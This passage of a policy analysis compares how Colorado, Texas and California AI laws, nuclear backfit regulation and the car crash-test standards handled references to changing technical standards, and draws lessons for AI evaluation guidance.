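Colorado's 2024 act offered companies the strongest legal protection for following a standard. A company that used AI for important decisions, such as who gets a job or a loan, had to take "reasonable care" to avoid discrimination. It could show reasonable care by running a risk-management programme consistent with the NIST framework, as Goodwin's *Colorado Enacts Law Repealing and Replacing Landmark Colorado AI Act* (2026) explains. The act also gave a defence to a company that discovered and corrected a violation and was otherwise following the framework.

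Companies never got to use this protection. The legislature delayed the act from February to June 2026. *Colorado Enacts Scaled-Back AI Law* (Scace, 2026) reports that on 27 April a federal court blocked the act's enforcement while a lawsuit continued. The governor signed a replacement on 14 May, but most of it, including the repeal of the old act, takes effect only on 1 January 2027. On a literal reading, the old duties therefore seem to have begun on 30 June, although the court order blocked their enforcement.

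Colorado's new law, *Senate Bill 26-189*, doesn't mention NIST. It requires companies to tell people when AI influences an important decision about them, and to offer a human review where that is commercially reasonable. Shook, Hardy & Bacon's *Colorado Hits Reset on AI Regulation* lists what legislators removed, including the duty of care, the risk-management programme and the defences. The firm considers the loss of the defences less important than it looks, which seems right because companies have less need of a defence once the duty is gone. Still, any company that had built a NIST programme mainly to satisfy Colorado had relied on a promise that the state withdrew.

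The new law also depends on unfinished rules. Colorado's attorney general must adopt regulations on notices and human review by 1 January 2027, the day the law takes effect. Companies could therefore receive the details on the day they have to follow them, though they will usually have 60 days to correct a violation. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026) notes that xAI's legal challenge may delay the law's start.

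The Texas law gives the NIST profile a smaller role than summaries of the law often suggest. It bans a short list of practices, such as developing AI with intent to discriminate unlawfully. A company that discovers a violation through outside feedback or its own testing escapes liability whether or not it follows the profile. A company that discovers one through an internal review is protected only if it "substantially complies" with the most recent version of the profile or with another recognised framework.

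California's law covers developers of the most powerful models and, in effect, lets them choose which standards to follow and which versions of those standards. Large developers must publish a safety framework that describes how they incorporate recognised standards and best practices, and then comply with it. They must review the framework at least once a year and, if they change it materially, publish the new version and their reasons within 30 days. The state can fine a large developer up to $1 million for failing to comply with its own framework.

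### When version 2 appears a month before the harm

Suppose a company sells software that screens prospective tenants. In March it finishes checking the software against version 1 of a framework. On 1 September the framework's publisher issues version 2, which adds a monthly test for errors that fall mainly on one ethnic group. The company plans to start the new test in December. On 1 October the software begins wrongly rejecting hundreds of applicants from one ethnic group.

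If a federal regulation had incorporated version 1, the company would still comply. Under 1 CFR 51.1, incorporation by reference makes an outside document part of a regulation, but only in the edition that the Director of the Federal Register has approved, and "[f]uture amendments or revisions of the publication are not included." The agency would have to amend its regulation before version 2 applied. A harmonised European standard would protect the company similarly until the old edition's withdrawal date.

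The company could still face a private lawsuit. American courts usually treat compliance with a regulation as evidence of reasonable care, but let the other side argue that a careful company would have done more. The applicants' lawyers could use version 2 to show that the company knew, or should have known, about the danger a month before the harm.

Colorado's 2024 act would have required a company's risk-management programme to be "reasonable considering" the latest version of the standard, so a judge could have accepted that a month was too short to introduce a new test. But the act's separate defence required compliance with the latest version and allowed no time for the change. Under a literal reading, the company would have lost that defence on the day version 2 came out.

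In Texas the accident probably wouldn't be a violation, because the ban on discrimination requires intent. If the attorney general did allege intent, and the company had found the problem through an internal review, the outcome would depend on the meaning of "substantially". The company's position would be weak, because even if version 1 were 95% the same as version 2, the missing 5% is the test that would have caught the error. The company could also argue that version 1 is itself a recognised framework, but a court might find that argument too convenient.

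California's law doesn't cover rental software, but the same dates could cause problems for a large AI developer. A developer that had promised in its published framework to follow "current NIST guidance" would have broken that promise on 1 September without changing its practices. If the framework named version 1 instead, the developer could wait until its annual review to update it. A careful lawyer would therefore have the framework cite the guidance by date.

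None of these American laws makes clear whether the latest version is the one current when the company released the product, when the harm occurred or when the state sued. They also don't specify whether a public draft counts as a version, and several of NIST's AI documents have stayed in draft. A change of title could also cause a dispute, since federal agencies now have to write "Super Intelligence" and the Texas law identifies the profile by a title containing "Artificial Intelligence".

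A 2018 Ohio law on data breaches solved most of these problems. It gives a business a defence against certain lawsuits if its security programme reasonably conforms to the current version of a recognised framework, such as NIST's for cyber-security. When the publisher issues a final revision, the business has one year from publication to conform to it. Under that wording, the rental company would keep its defence until the following September and would know exactly when it ended. A year may be too long for tests of the most advanced AI models, but a legislature could choose three or six months.

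### Who decides what the law requires

A more basic objection from lawyers is that "latest version" clauses let whoever revises the referenced document change the law. Voters can't remove the committee that revises a technical guide the way they can remove a legislator who votes for a bad rule.

The Supreme Court of Pennsylvania accepted this objection in *Protz v. Workers' Compensation Appeal Board* in 2017. State law required doctors to rate injured workers' disabilities under "the most recent edition" of a guide from the American Medical Association. A worker rated below 50% could lose the right to unlimited benefits. Mary Ann Protz, who had injured her knee, was rated at 10% under the sixth edition, although the fourth was current when the legislature passed the law. The court struck the provision down, noting that the association could revise its guide every ten years or every ten weeks,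 and that the legislature had given it no instructions for doing so.

Other courts have been more permissive. New Mexico's supreme court upheld a similar clause in 1996, partly because the association wrote its guide for doctors everywhere and had no particular interest in New Mexico's law. Supporters of the AI clauses can add that NIST is a public agency and that its framework is voluntary and only helps a company defend itself. The Texas law also accepts other recognised frameworks, and a state legislature that dislikes a revision can amend its own law.

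This is a good reply when the law offers an optional defence with alternatives. It would be much weaker if a state required every company to follow the latest version, because a federal agency could then impose new duties that no state legislator had considered. Although NIST is independent of state politics, it is still subject to federal politics. In July 2025 the White House told NIST to remove references to misinformation, climate change, and diversity, equity and inclusion from its AI framework. Colorado was then relying on the latest version of that framework to help prevent discrimination, so a federal change could have weakened a protection that Colorado's legislators had chosen. A revision of voluntary guidance is also much harder to challenge in court than the reversal of a binding rule.

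Naming a fixed edition avoids this problem, but somebody then has to keep the law up to date. In 2003, the federal agency that runs Medicare, the health insurance programme for older Americans, adopted the 2000 edition of a fire-safety code for hospitals. It didn't move to the 2012 edition until 2016, although it had allowed hospitals to use parts of the newer text by waiver. In 2018, Pennsylvania's legislature responded to the *Protz* decision by naming the sixth edition of the medical guide, in its second printing of April 2009. The American Medical Association has updated the guide several times since 2021, but the law still names the 2009 printing.

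## Nuclear power: new requirements for plants already being built

Governments can cause trouble by changing requirements too often as well as too rarely. In the 1970s, American utilities were building nuclear plants while regulators were still working out how safe the plants had to be. A utility could spend years building to a design the regulator had accepted and then have to tear out part of the plant. Many of the changes were justified, because reactors were growing in size faster than engineers could test them. The regulator did not adopt a lasting rule on when it could impose new requirements on an approved plant until 1988.

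### Reactors that outgrew the evidence

In 1963 General Electric agreed to build the Oyster Creek plant in New Jersey for a fixed price of $66 million. The company expected to lose money but hoped to create a market. In 1967 alone, utilities ordered 31 reactors. Oyster Creek had a capacity of 515 megawatts, when operating experience was limited to units of about 200 megawatts. Before Oyster Creek started up in 1969, the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC), which both promoted and regulated nuclear power, had issued construction permits for 38 larger reactors. Twenty-eight of them were between 800 and 1,100 megawatts.

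Between 1965 and 1970, the AEC's regulatory staff grew by about 50% and its caseload by about 600%, according to a history of the period by the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which took over the AEC's regulatory work in 1975. Each employee therefore had nearly five times as much work, and the average wait for a construction permit rose from about a year to more than 18 months.

A utility got a construction permit based on a preliminary design, then applied for an operating licence when the plant was nearly finished. The permit didn't guarantee the licence. The Supreme Court noted in 1961 that a company built "at its own risk" and that the AEC couldn't consider the money already spent when judging safety.

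At first the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) had few fixed rules, because it didn't want to stifle a young industry. According to an early AEC paper, it began writing general design criteria partly to speed up licensing. The first draft, in November 1965, had 27 criteria, the second, in July 1967, had 70, and the final version, in February 1971, had 55. They were mostly principles. For example, one required a system for "abundant" emergency cooling that would still work if any single component failed, but it didn't specify how many pumps to install.

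The AEC warned builders that the first draft was incomplete. The Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards' *General Design Criteria for Nuclear Power Plant Construction Permits* (1967) quotes the draft's statement that "additional criteria will be needed" to evaluate a detailed design. But utilities couldn't wait for the final text. The owner of the Browns Ferry plant in Alabama assessed its design against the 1967 draft, using the interpretation current when it applied for an operating licence. The fixed text gave the owner only limited protection, because the interpretation could change during construction.

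From late 1970 the AEC also issued safety guides, later renamed regulatory guides, which described methods its staff would accept. By mid-1978 the series for power reactors had reached number 143. A utility could use a different method if it proved that the method was good enough, much as a company in Europe can depart from a harmonised standard. But a utility paying interest on an unfinished plant had a strong reason to follow the guides.

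### An emergency rule and 135 days of hearings

The AEC had long treated the containment building, the heavy structure around a reactor, as the last defence against a release of radiation. In 1967 an expert group concluded that a melted core might break through it. Preventing a meltdown therefore became much more important, and that depended on the emergency cooling system, which floods the core with water if a pipe breaks.

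In late 1970 and early 1971, researchers in Idaho tested the idea on an electrically heated model core 9 inches long, compared with 144 inches for a real core. Steam pressure blocked the emergency water, and about 90% of it flowed out through the broken pipe without reaching the core. The result cast doubt on the calculations that the AEC had used to approve the real systems, but it didn't prove that those systems would fail, because the model differed from a real reactor in many ways.

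The AEC tried to keep the tests quiet and settle the matter quickly. In June 1971, before its own task force had finished, it published interim criteria that took effect at once. These limited the calculated temperature of the metal tubes around the fuel after a pipe break to 2,300°F (1,260°C). The AEC let the builders decide how to comply, but in practice some plants would have to run at lower power.

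Critics called the criteria vague, and some scientists at the AEC's own laboratories had doubts about them. The AEC decided to hold one set of hearings for all plants instead of repeating the argument in every licensing case. The hearings began in early 1972, ran for 135 days spread over a year and a half, and produced more than 22,000 pages of transcript. They exposed disagreements among the AEC's experts and damaged the agency's reputation.

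The AEC adopted the final rule at the end of 1973. It lowered the temperature limit to 2,200°F (1,204°C), limited oxidation to 17% of the tubes' thickness, and required cautious assumptions, such as 20% more leftover heat than the standard estimate. The NRC's *No Undue Risk*, a history of safety improvements at operating plants, reports that some manufacturers had to change their fuel significantly and that one utility closed an older plant instead of upgrading it.

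The interim rule was hasty, but it gave regulators something to enforce during the two and a half years they needed to examine the evidence. The final rule also separated the safety limit from the method of calculation. In 1988 the NRC kept the 2,200°F limit but let utilities use either the older method or more realistic calculations that accounted for uncertainty.

### The accidents that the rules had missed

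On 22 March 1975 a technician at Browns Ferry used a candle to look for air leaks around electrical cables and set fire to the foam that sealed them. The fire burned for about seven and a half hours and destroyed more than 1,600 cables, including 628 connected to safety equipment. Staff avoided water for fear of short circuits, but they put the fire out within minutes once they used it.

The AEC had favoured carbon dioxide over water for electrical fires without doing research to support the choice, although insurance experts had recommended adding sprinklers or hoses. After the fire, the NRC asked for better barriers, detectors and training, and in 1980 it made many of the changes compulsory. One rule required utilities to keep cables for duplicate safety systems 20 feet (about 6 metres) apart with nothing combustible between them, unless they could justify another arrangement. Tests done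 after the rule was set showed that 20 feet wasn't enough without other protection.

On 28 March 1979, a relief valve stuck open at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania and let cooling water escape. The emergency cooling system worked, but the operators misread their instruments and reduced its flow to a trickle. About half the core melted, although the containment building held and very little radiation escaped.

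The cooling hearings had concentrated on the sudden break of a large pipe. Regulators had spent years improving the rules for that type of accident while doing little about small leaks, which were more likely. The Reactor Safety Study, a government estimate of accident risks published in 1975, found that small leaks and human error contributed more to the danger than large breaks did. Critics had good reasons to question the study's overall probabilities, but it was right about which failures deserved attention.

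The NRC then changed its requirements on operator training, control rooms, emergency procedures and hydrogen control. It stopped issuing operating licences. It allowed fuel loading and low-power tests again in February 1980 and issued the next full-power licence that August. Over the following nine years it licensed more than 40 other reactors, most of which had received construction permits in the mid-1970s.

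The Shoreham plant on Long Island, which had received its construction permit in 1973, was late in construction when the NRC began requiring an evacuation plan for everyone within 10 miles of a reactor. The rule applied to both operating and unfinished plants. New York's government refused to take part in the planning, a problem the owner could not have solved by improving the reactor. The owner eventually agreed never to run the plant commercially.

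### How the backfit rule came to restrain regulators

A backfit is a new requirement for a plant that has already been approved. The US Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) adopted its first backfit rule in 1970. Under that rule, the commission could order a change that would provide "substantial, additional protection which is required for the public health and safety", and it could always enforce existing rules and licence conditions.

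This was a weak restraint, since the AEC didn't have to compare benefits with costs or publish an analysis of each change. By 1976 regulators had required 64 safety upgrades at Humboldt Bay, a small Californian plant that opened in 1962. The D.C. Circuit's *Union of Concerned Scientists v. U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission* (1987) describes criticism of the rule from both sides. The presidential commission on Three Mile Island found that the rule hadn't made the NRC systematically consider whether older plants needed improvement. The head of the NRC's own reform task force complained in 1985 that backfits had cost consumers "billions of dollars" and might sometimes have reduced safety. Both complaints could be true if staff ordered changes without ranking them by risk.

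Congress's auditor, the GAO, wanted a clearer definition of a backfit. It also recommended that utilities should have to follow new staff positions only if a senior official had imposed them on the basis of a documented analysis. The NRC's 1985 rule did much of this and set a test with two parts:

1. The change must substantially increase the overall protection of the public or national security.
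2. That increase must justify the direct and indirect costs.

A change with a tiny benefit fails the first part even if it is cheap, and a useful change may fail the second if it is extremely expensive. Staff had to consider nine factors, including lost operating time, workers' radiation exposure and the possibility that added complexity would make the plant less safe.

Suppose a new pump would cut the chance of a severe accident by 1 in 100,000 a year at a plant with 30 years left to run. If the accident would expose the public to a total dose of 5 million person-rem (the sum of everyone's individual doses in rem), the expected benefit is

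(1/100,000) × 30 × 5,000,000 = 1,500 person-rem.

In the 1980s the NRC usually valued each person-rem avoided at $1,000, so the pump would be worth about $1.5 million. If engineers had underestimated the reduction in risk by a factor of ten, it would be worth $15 million. If the accident would also cause $5 billion of economic damage, counting that damage would double the original estimate to $3 million.

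The Union of Concerned Scientists, a campaign group, argued that the rule relied too much on uncertain risk estimates and ignored the money saved by preventing an accident. Its main argument was that the law barred the NRC from considering costs in any backfit decision.

The court accepted only part of this argument and didn't rule on the objections to the calculations. It held that the law created two levels of safety. The NRC must ensure "adequate protection" and may not consider cost when deciding what counts as adequate or when enforcing that level at a particular plant. Above that level, it may weigh costs and benefits. The 1985 rule seemed to exempt adequate protection from the cost test, but the NRC had told the court it would consider costs if it raised the required level, so the court struck down the whole rule.

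The revised rule of 1988 has three exceptions to the cost test:

- **Compliance:** the change brings a plant into line with existing rules, its licence or the owner's written commitments.
- **Adequate protection:** the plant needs the change to be safe enough.
- **A new level of adequate protection:** the NRC is defining or redefining what "safe enough" means.

The NRC may still consider cost when it chooses between two ways of reaching the required level. The same court upheld this version in July 1989, according to ELR's *Union of Concerned Scientists v. NRC* (1989).

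The exceptions are open to interpretation. In 2015 NRC staff used the compliance exception to demand changes at two Illinois plants, Byron and Braidwood, although the agency had approved the relevant safety analysis years earlier. The owner appealed and won the next year. Without such a limit on the exception, regulators could avoid the cost test by reinterpreting an old rule and accusing the owner of breaking it. The NRC can also broaden what counts as adequate protection. After the Fukushima accident in 2011, an NRC task force called it "an evolving safety standard", and the agency, without applying the cost test, ordered every plant to prepare for a long loss of power.

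The rule also came too late to help most builders. NRC's *Plant-Specific Backfit Procedure* protects a plant from the date of its construction permit only if the permit was issued after 1 May 1985. Plants with earlier permits gained protection later, in some cases shortly before their owners applied for an operating licence. Utilities had ordered no new reactors since 1978, so almost every plant then under construction had spent years without the rule's full protection.

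### How much the changes cost

In 2008, the Congressional Budget Office (CBO) published a comparison of utilities' first cost estimates and the final costs for 75 American reactors, based on Energy Department data. The costs are in 2006 dollars per kilowatt of capacity and exclude interest.

| Construction began | Reactors | Estimated cost | Actual cost | Average overrun |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1966–67 | 11 | $612 | $1,279 | 109% |
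| 1968–69 | 26 | $741 | $2,180 | 194% |
| 1970–71 | 12 | $829 | $2,889 | 248% |
| 1972–73 | 7 | $1,220 | $3,882 | 218% |
| 1974–75 | 14 | $1,263 | $4,817 | 281% |
| 1976–77 | 5 | $1,630 | $4,377 | 169% |

Even the reactors begun in 1966 and 1967 cost twice as much as their owners expected, so overruns didn't start with Three Mile Island. But we can't tell from these figures how much of the increase came from new rules, because a utility that underestimated how much concrete it needed would have an overrun even if the rules never changed.

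In 1981, the energy economist Charles Komanoff tried to separate the causes of rising nuclear costs. He compared 46 nuclear plants with 116 coal plants and found that between 1971 and 1978 the real cost of nuclear capacity rose 142%, while that of coal rose 68%. Coal builders faced similar wages and material prices, and much of their increase paid for pollution controls. Komanoff attributed most of the nuclear increase to tighter safety requirements. But his statistical model used the size of the nuclear industry as a proxy for regulation, and other things grew over the same years, including plant complexity and the shortage of experienced builders.

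Bernard Cohen, a physicist who supported nuclear power, reported in 1990 that new requirements during the 1970s had increased the steel in a plant of a given output by 41%, the concrete by 27% and the length of piping by 50%. He concluded that regulation had quadrupled construction costs. The extra materials alone can't explain an increase that large. Cohen argued that changes during construction also caused rework and delay, while crews waited for new drawings and interest accumulated on the money already spent.

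In 2020, Philip Eash-Gates and colleagues at MIT found a larger role for other causes. In cost records for standard designs, "soft" costs such as supervision and engineering made up more than half of the increase between 1976 and 1987. In a separate model, the cost of the containment building more than doubled between 1976 and 2017, only partly because of safety rules. Falling productivity on building sites was another important cause. These findings are good evidence that regulation wasn't the only cause, but they don't show how much it contributed, because some of the supervisors and engineers were there to inspect work or redesign it to meet new requirements.

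Differences between plants built at about the same time support the MIT view. Florida's St. Lucie 2 received its construction permit in 1977. Despite the changes after Three Mile Island, it entered service about six years later and cost around $1.4 billion. Shoreham was about the same size and cost more than $5 billion. It began earlier and faced much stronger local opposition, but New York's utility regulators also blamed about $1.4 billion of its cost on poor management.

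Changing requirements probably account for a large part of the cost increase, though nobody has established a reliable percentage. How much a change added depended heavily on when it was made. Moving a cable on a drawing costs little, but moving it after workers have filled the surrounding tunnel with pipes can delay everyone else on the site. An AI developer can usually repeat a safety test in days or weeks, so a new test protocol should cost it far less than a new piping rule cost a utility with a half-built plant.

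### What the changes did for safety

Some of the changes worked well. In 1984 the NRC required plants to install backup protection in case the control rods, which stop the nuclear reaction, failed to drop into the core during a malfunction. A 2003 review found that the rule had improved safety for less money than expected. Another review that year found that the 1988 rule on losing all mains and backup power had reduced risk by more than the NRC predicted, and that the gains were usually largest at the most vulnerable plants. The NRC was reviewing its own rules in both cases, but it had set numerical targets that others could check.

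Regulators could also act too slowly. The AEC's safety advisers raised the control-rod problem in 1969, 15 years before the rule. At Browns Ferry in 1980, 76 of 185 control rods failed to go in fully on the first attempt during a routine shutdown.

The NRC was also slow to deal with a risk to the drains that collect water for emergency pumps. In 1985 it decided that the risk of loose insulation blocking them didn't justify a change at every plant. Seven years later, insulation clogged the equivalent equipment at a Swedish reactor. American plants eventually installed much larger filters, but the NRC was still settling the last cases in 2012. Its 1985 decision may have been reasonable on the evidence available, but the tests hadn't shown how little debris could cause trouble.

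A review of ten older plants, begun in 1977, offered a better way to choose which changes to require. NRC staff compared each plant with current criteria and, from 1980, estimated how much risk each difference created. Many differences needed no action or only a new procedure, while others needed new equipment. This took longer than applying every new rule to every plant, but it directed money to the weaknesses that mattered for safety.

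It is harder to prove that the whole programme made plants safer. Serious incidents fell roughly tenfold between 1990 and 2000, but the industry had also created its own body to improve training and management. The NRC never fully evaluated its 1991 maintenance rule, and maintenance had begun to improve before the rule took effect.

### Approving a design before anyone builds it

In 1989 the NRC introduced a system, Part 52, that moves most decisions ahead of construction. The NRC's *Early Site Permits, Standard Design Certifications, and Combined Licenses* names its three main kinds of approval. A manufacturer can have a standard design certified, and a utility can separately have a site approved. The utility then applies for a combined licence to build and operate the plant, and can rely on both approvals without rearguing the same questions. Before the plant starts up, the NRC checks that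 the builder has passed the tests and met the criteria listed in the licence.

Certified designs have their own protection against backfits. The NRC can still order changes needed for adequate protection, but it faces strict limits on reopening questions it has settled. This requires manufacturers to provide much more detail at the start than the old construction permits did, especially on the parts that matter most to safety.

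The system made approval more predictable but didn't produce many plants. The NRC certified its first two designs in 1997, but nobody built either in the United States. The agency hired more staff in the 2000s to handle a wave of applications, and Congress increased its budget by two-thirds, but the expected boom never came (Energy Innovation Reform Project, 2026). Cheap natural gas and weak growth in electricity demand had made new reactors unattractive.

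The only American reactors completed under the system are two at Vogtle, in Georgia. They received their combined licences in 2012 and entered service in 2023 and 2024, about seven years late. The project cost roughly $35 billion, compared with an original estimate of about $14 billion. In South Carolina, utilities abandoned two reactors of the same design in 2017 after spending around $9 billion.

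Regulation caused some of the trouble. A 2009 rule on aircraft crashes required design changes after the original certification, though before the NRC issued the Vogtle licences. But stable requirements couldn't compensate for an inexperienced supply chain. The builders started before the detailed plans were finished, prefabricated parts arrived late or defective, and the main contractor, Westinghouse, went bankrupt.

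Advance approval protects a builder from the regulator's changes to a design, but it also makes small departures by the builder more troublesome, because they need permission. In 2012 inspectors found that steel reinforcement in Vogtle's foundations didn't match the certified design. The builders had to obtain a licence amendment before pouring the concrete, even though the dispute didn't involve a new safety rule.

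The NRC is now revising the licensing system again. *NRC Proposes Landmark Reactor Licensing Overhaul* (Patel, 2026) describes a 553-page proposal published in July. The NRC has adopted a separate rule that lets companies use earlier approvals of demonstration reactors by the Energy Department or the Department of War when they apply to build commercial versions. The rule could spare companies from repeating useful tests, but it could also bring back the problem of the 1960s if the commercial reactor is much larger than the demonstration.

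## Car safety: a crash-test dummy and the courts

Unlike a nuclear plant, a new car in the United States doesn't need government approval before it goes on sale. Under the National Traffic and Motor Vehicle Safety Act of 1966, officials write safety standards, manufacturers certify that their own cars comply, and officials check some of the cars later. A manufacturer therefore needs to know that the government's test will give the same result as its own. In 1972 a court delayed the most ambitious of the early standards because its test was too loosely defined. The standard then changed several more times, mostly for political reasons, and one of the lawsuits over it became a leading American case on how an agency may reverse its own policy.

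### Existing practice first, new technology later

Congress gave the new car safety agency until 31 January 1967, less than five months, to issue its first standards, and told it to base them on existing ones. *From Command and Control to Collaboration and Deference* (Mashaw and Harfst, 2017) describes this first set as codifying what the industry already did. One early rule required windscreen washers to meet a practice recommended by the Society of Automotive Engineers (SAE), according to *Testimony of Cary Coglianese* (2013), a law professor's evidence to the Senate. The federal workplace safety agency later began similarly, by borrowing limits on chemical exposure.

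Standard 208, published in February 1967, required seat belts, but few people wore them. Around 1972, only 20% to 30% of occupants used lap belts, and 1% to 5% used lap and shoulder belts together. Because belt use was so low, the agency had proposed in 1969 to require "passive restraints", such as airbags, which protect occupants without any action on their part. Manufacturers could choose the device, but when the car hit a barrier at 30 miles per hour (48 km/h), readings from instruments inside a crash-test dummy had to stay within set injury limits.

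The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), which took over the work in 1970, and its parent department kept changing the date.

| Decision | When cars would need passive restraints |
|---|---|
| July 1969, first notice | January 1972 |
| May 1970, proposal | January 1973 |
| November 1970, final rule | July 1973 for front seats, July 1974 for all |
| February 1972, amendment | August 1975, with other options until then |
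| December 1972, court decision | After the agency specified a better dummy |
| 1976, Secretary Coleman | No requirement, only a trial |
| 1977, Secretary Adams | Model years 1982 to 1984, largest cars first |
| October 1981, Reagan administration | No requirement |
| 1984, new rule | Phased in from September 1986 |

### A test that two laboratories could not repeat

Chrysler, Ford, American Motors, Jeep and an importers' association challenged the standard in a federal appeals court, arguing that the agency could require only devices that were ready to install. The Sixth Circuit rejected that argument in *Chrysler Corporation v. Department of Transportation* (1972). It reasoned that Congress had wanted to make the industry develop new safety technology, and that an agency limited to existing devices could never require an improvement that manufacturers hadn't already made. The court said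 the agency could make companies spend more on safety research than they wanted to, but couldn't demand the impossible or put a company out of business.

The companies also complained that the agency had changed the standard so often that they couldn't tell what to build. By then it had issued 24 notices. The judges found the changes lawful, since Congress had given the agency power to amend its standards. They added that most of the changes had come from the companies' own requests and had generally relaxed or postponed the requirements.

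The court ruled against the agency on the dummy. The 1966 Act requires standards to be "stated in objective terms", and the judges took this to mean that a test must be "capable of producing identical results when test conditions are exactly duplicated". Standard 208 relied on an SAE specification that allowed the dummy's neck to be stiff or floppy and its chest and head to vary widely. The SAE's committee had warned that the document described a research tool and was suitable only as a guide.

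These differences mattered because of how testers score head injuries. In 1972 the agency adopted a formula that is still in use:

HIC = the highest value of (t₂ − t₁) × a^2.5

HIC stands for "head injury criterion", and a is the average acceleration of the dummy's head between times t₁ and t₂, in multiples of gravity. Testers use whichever interval gives the highest score, and the limit was 1,000. Because of the exponent, a 10% increase in head acceleration raises the score by 27%. A car that scored 850 with one dummy could score 1,079 with another and fail, even though both dummies met the specification.

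The agency had promised not to penalise a company if their test results differed only because the dummies did. The judges called this promise "illusory" because officials would have to decide why the results differed, which is a matter of opinion. They told the agency to write a better specification and then give manufacturers a reasonable time before passive restraints became compulsory.

Judge William Miller dissented on this point. He thought the injury limits were the standard and the dummy was only a way to check compliance. He read "objective" to mean only that the result was measurable, and he thought the agency could make the industry help develop the test. His approach would have kept pressure on manufacturers while engineers improved the dummy. But manufacturers would have had to design airbags without knowing how the government's dummy would move, so the majority had the better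 argument about what companies needed.

### A dummy built from drawings

In 1973 the agency created Part 572, a section of the federal regulations that describes crash-test dummies in detail. The first dummy it described was Hybrid II, which represents an average-sized man. Coglianese says the new specification took about nine months.

*The Process of Evalution and Documentation of Crash Test Dummies* (Rhule, Rhule and Donnelly, 2005) describes how the agency approves a new dummy. Staff buy several, from more than one manufacturer if possible, take them apart and compare each piece with the engineering drawings. They test parts such as the head, neck and chest separately before running full crash tests. They check whether one dummy gives the same result each time (repeatability) and whether different dummies agree (reproducibility). Two samples of a dummy representing a ten-year-old child,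 from different manufacturers, weighed 77.15 and 78.08 pounds (about 35 kg), against a target of 77.61 pounds with a tolerance of 2 pounds either way.

In practice, the agency allows results to vary within limits. For one design of instrumented leg, staff tested samples from several manufacturers three times each and set the acceptable range at 10% above or below the average. Companies can plan around a published tolerance, whereas under the old specification they had to guess how far two dummies might differ.

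Laboratories typically repeat the tests on parts of the dummy immediately before and after a crash to check that it was working properly. An AI institute could similarly keep one model unchanged and run it before and after each evaluation. If that model's score moved by more than an agreed amount, the testers would know that their software or scoring had changed.

### The option that drivers hated

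Nine months was a short delay, but passive restraints didn't start to become compulsory until September 1986. Much of the remaining delay began with a side effect of the court's decision. The February 1972 amendment had let manufacturers instead fit an ignition interlock, which stops a car from starting until the people in front fasten their belts. The other options from August 1973 depended on the dummy, so the decision postponed them indefinitely and left only the interlock.

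Ford, which had asked for the interlock option, then argued that the agency had to reconsider that option too, because the belts also had to pass the dummy test. In *Ford Motor Company v. National Highway Traffic Safety Administration* (1973), the Sixth Circuit kept the interlock and applied an older standard for the strength and construction of belts. Because that standard already existed, the court could remove the faulty dummy test without leaving the belts unregulated.

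The ruling about a badly specified dummy had put interlocks into new cars, which the judges can hardly have intended. Many drivers were furious that their cars wouldn't start. In late 1974 Congress banned compulsory interlocks and gave itself the power to veto future rules on restraints other than belts.

In 1976 William Coleman, the Secretary of Transportation, found passive restraints practical and effective, but he feared another public revolt, so he arranged for manufacturers to sell up to 500,000 cars with them as a trial. His successor, Brock Adams, reopened the question within four months and made the restraints compulsory. Both men accepted an estimate that the devices could prevent about 9,000 deaths a year. Adams thought the public would tolerate airbags because, unlike interlocks, they didn't require anyone to do anything.

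Opponents sued, but the D.C. Circuit upheld the new rule in *Pacific Legal Foundation v. Department of Transportation* (1979). The court required an agency that reverses a policy to show that it is doing so knowingly and not just ignoring the old policy. Adams had met this requirement by explaining why he disagreed with Coleman about the public's reaction.

The Reagan administration dropped the requirement in October 1981, ten months before it was due to start. Officials had expected airbags in 60% of new cars, but manufacturers now planned to put automatic belts in about 99%, and owners could detach most of these belts and leave them detached. The administration concluded that the rule might save few lives. Insurers challenged the decision in *State Farm Mutual Automobile Insurance Co* (1982) and won. The government and the manufacturers appealed.

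In 1983 the U.S. Supreme Court held that an agency's decision to revoke a car safety standard must pass the same legal test as a decision to issue one. All nine justices faulted the agency for not considering the obvious alternative. If the problem was detachable belts, it could have required airbags, and it never explained why it hadn't. Five justices also thought it had dismissed automatic belts too quickly. The other four found its explanation for that adequate, and added that a newly elected administration is entitled to weigh costs and benefits differently from the last one.

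The *State Farm* decision required the agency to reconsider and give reasons, but not to restore the rule. According to a Department of Justice brief, the Transportation Department issued a new version the next year, with a four-year phase-in from September 1986. All new cars needed passive restraints by September 1989, 14 years after the date set in the 1972 rule. In 1991 Congress required airbags specifically.

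### Changing a position after *State Farm*

Three later Supreme Court decisions refine what an agency owes people when it changes course.

*FCC v. Fox Television Stations* (2009) concerned a broadcasting regulator that had begun to treat single swear words on television as indecent. The Court held that an agency must acknowledge a change of policy and give good reasons for the new one, but needn't prove the new policy is better than the old. The agency has to explain more if the new policy contradicts its earlier findings of fact, or if people have relied heavily on the old policy.

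*Encino Motorcars v. Navarro* (2016) concerned a Labor Department rule that reversed the department's decades-old position on overtime pay for some employees of car dealers. Dealers had organised their pay around the old position, and the department gave almost no explanation for the change. The Court refused to defer to the new rule. An agency can still change a policy that people have relied on, but it has to consider that reliance and explain why the change is worth the disruption.

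Since *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo* (2024), judges must decide for themselves what an unclear law means. For 40 years before that, they had accepted an agency's reasonable reading, even if the agency had once read the law differently. They may still give weight to the agency's view, especially if the agency adopted it soon after the law passed and has kept to it since. An agency that keeps revising its interpretation is therefore less likely to persuade a judge.

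These rulings all concern binding federal rules. They apply much less often to voluntary guidance, because American courts normally review only final agency actions that have legal consequences. A public draft isn't final, and advice that anyone may ignore usually has no legal consequences. NIST could probably withdraw its draft on AI benchmarks without giving a reason, and a company that had built its testing around the draft would have little chance of winning a lawsuit.

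People's reliance on informal guidance can still count when an agency replaces it with a binding rule, as in *Encino*, where the old position came from an opinion letter and a staff handbook. Guidance may also be open to challenge if officials treat it as compulsory, such as by refusing to buy any AI model that departs from it. In 2020 the Supreme Court applied the reliance principle to the cancellation of an immigration programme that the government had created by memorandum, because the programme gave people real benefits. State laws that protect companies for following NIST's framework make the question harder, since a company could lose its defence when NIST revises the framework. But the state attached those consequences, so a court might still treat NIST's revision as mere advice.

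*Loper Bright* matters only when guidance interprets a law. A recommendation about how many tokens to give a model does not, so NIST would gain nothing under that decision by keeping the number constant. The requirement that tests be objective comes from the wording of the 1966 Act, and an AI institute has to meet it only if its own legislation contains similar wording.

### Whether the courts pushed the agency from rules to recalls

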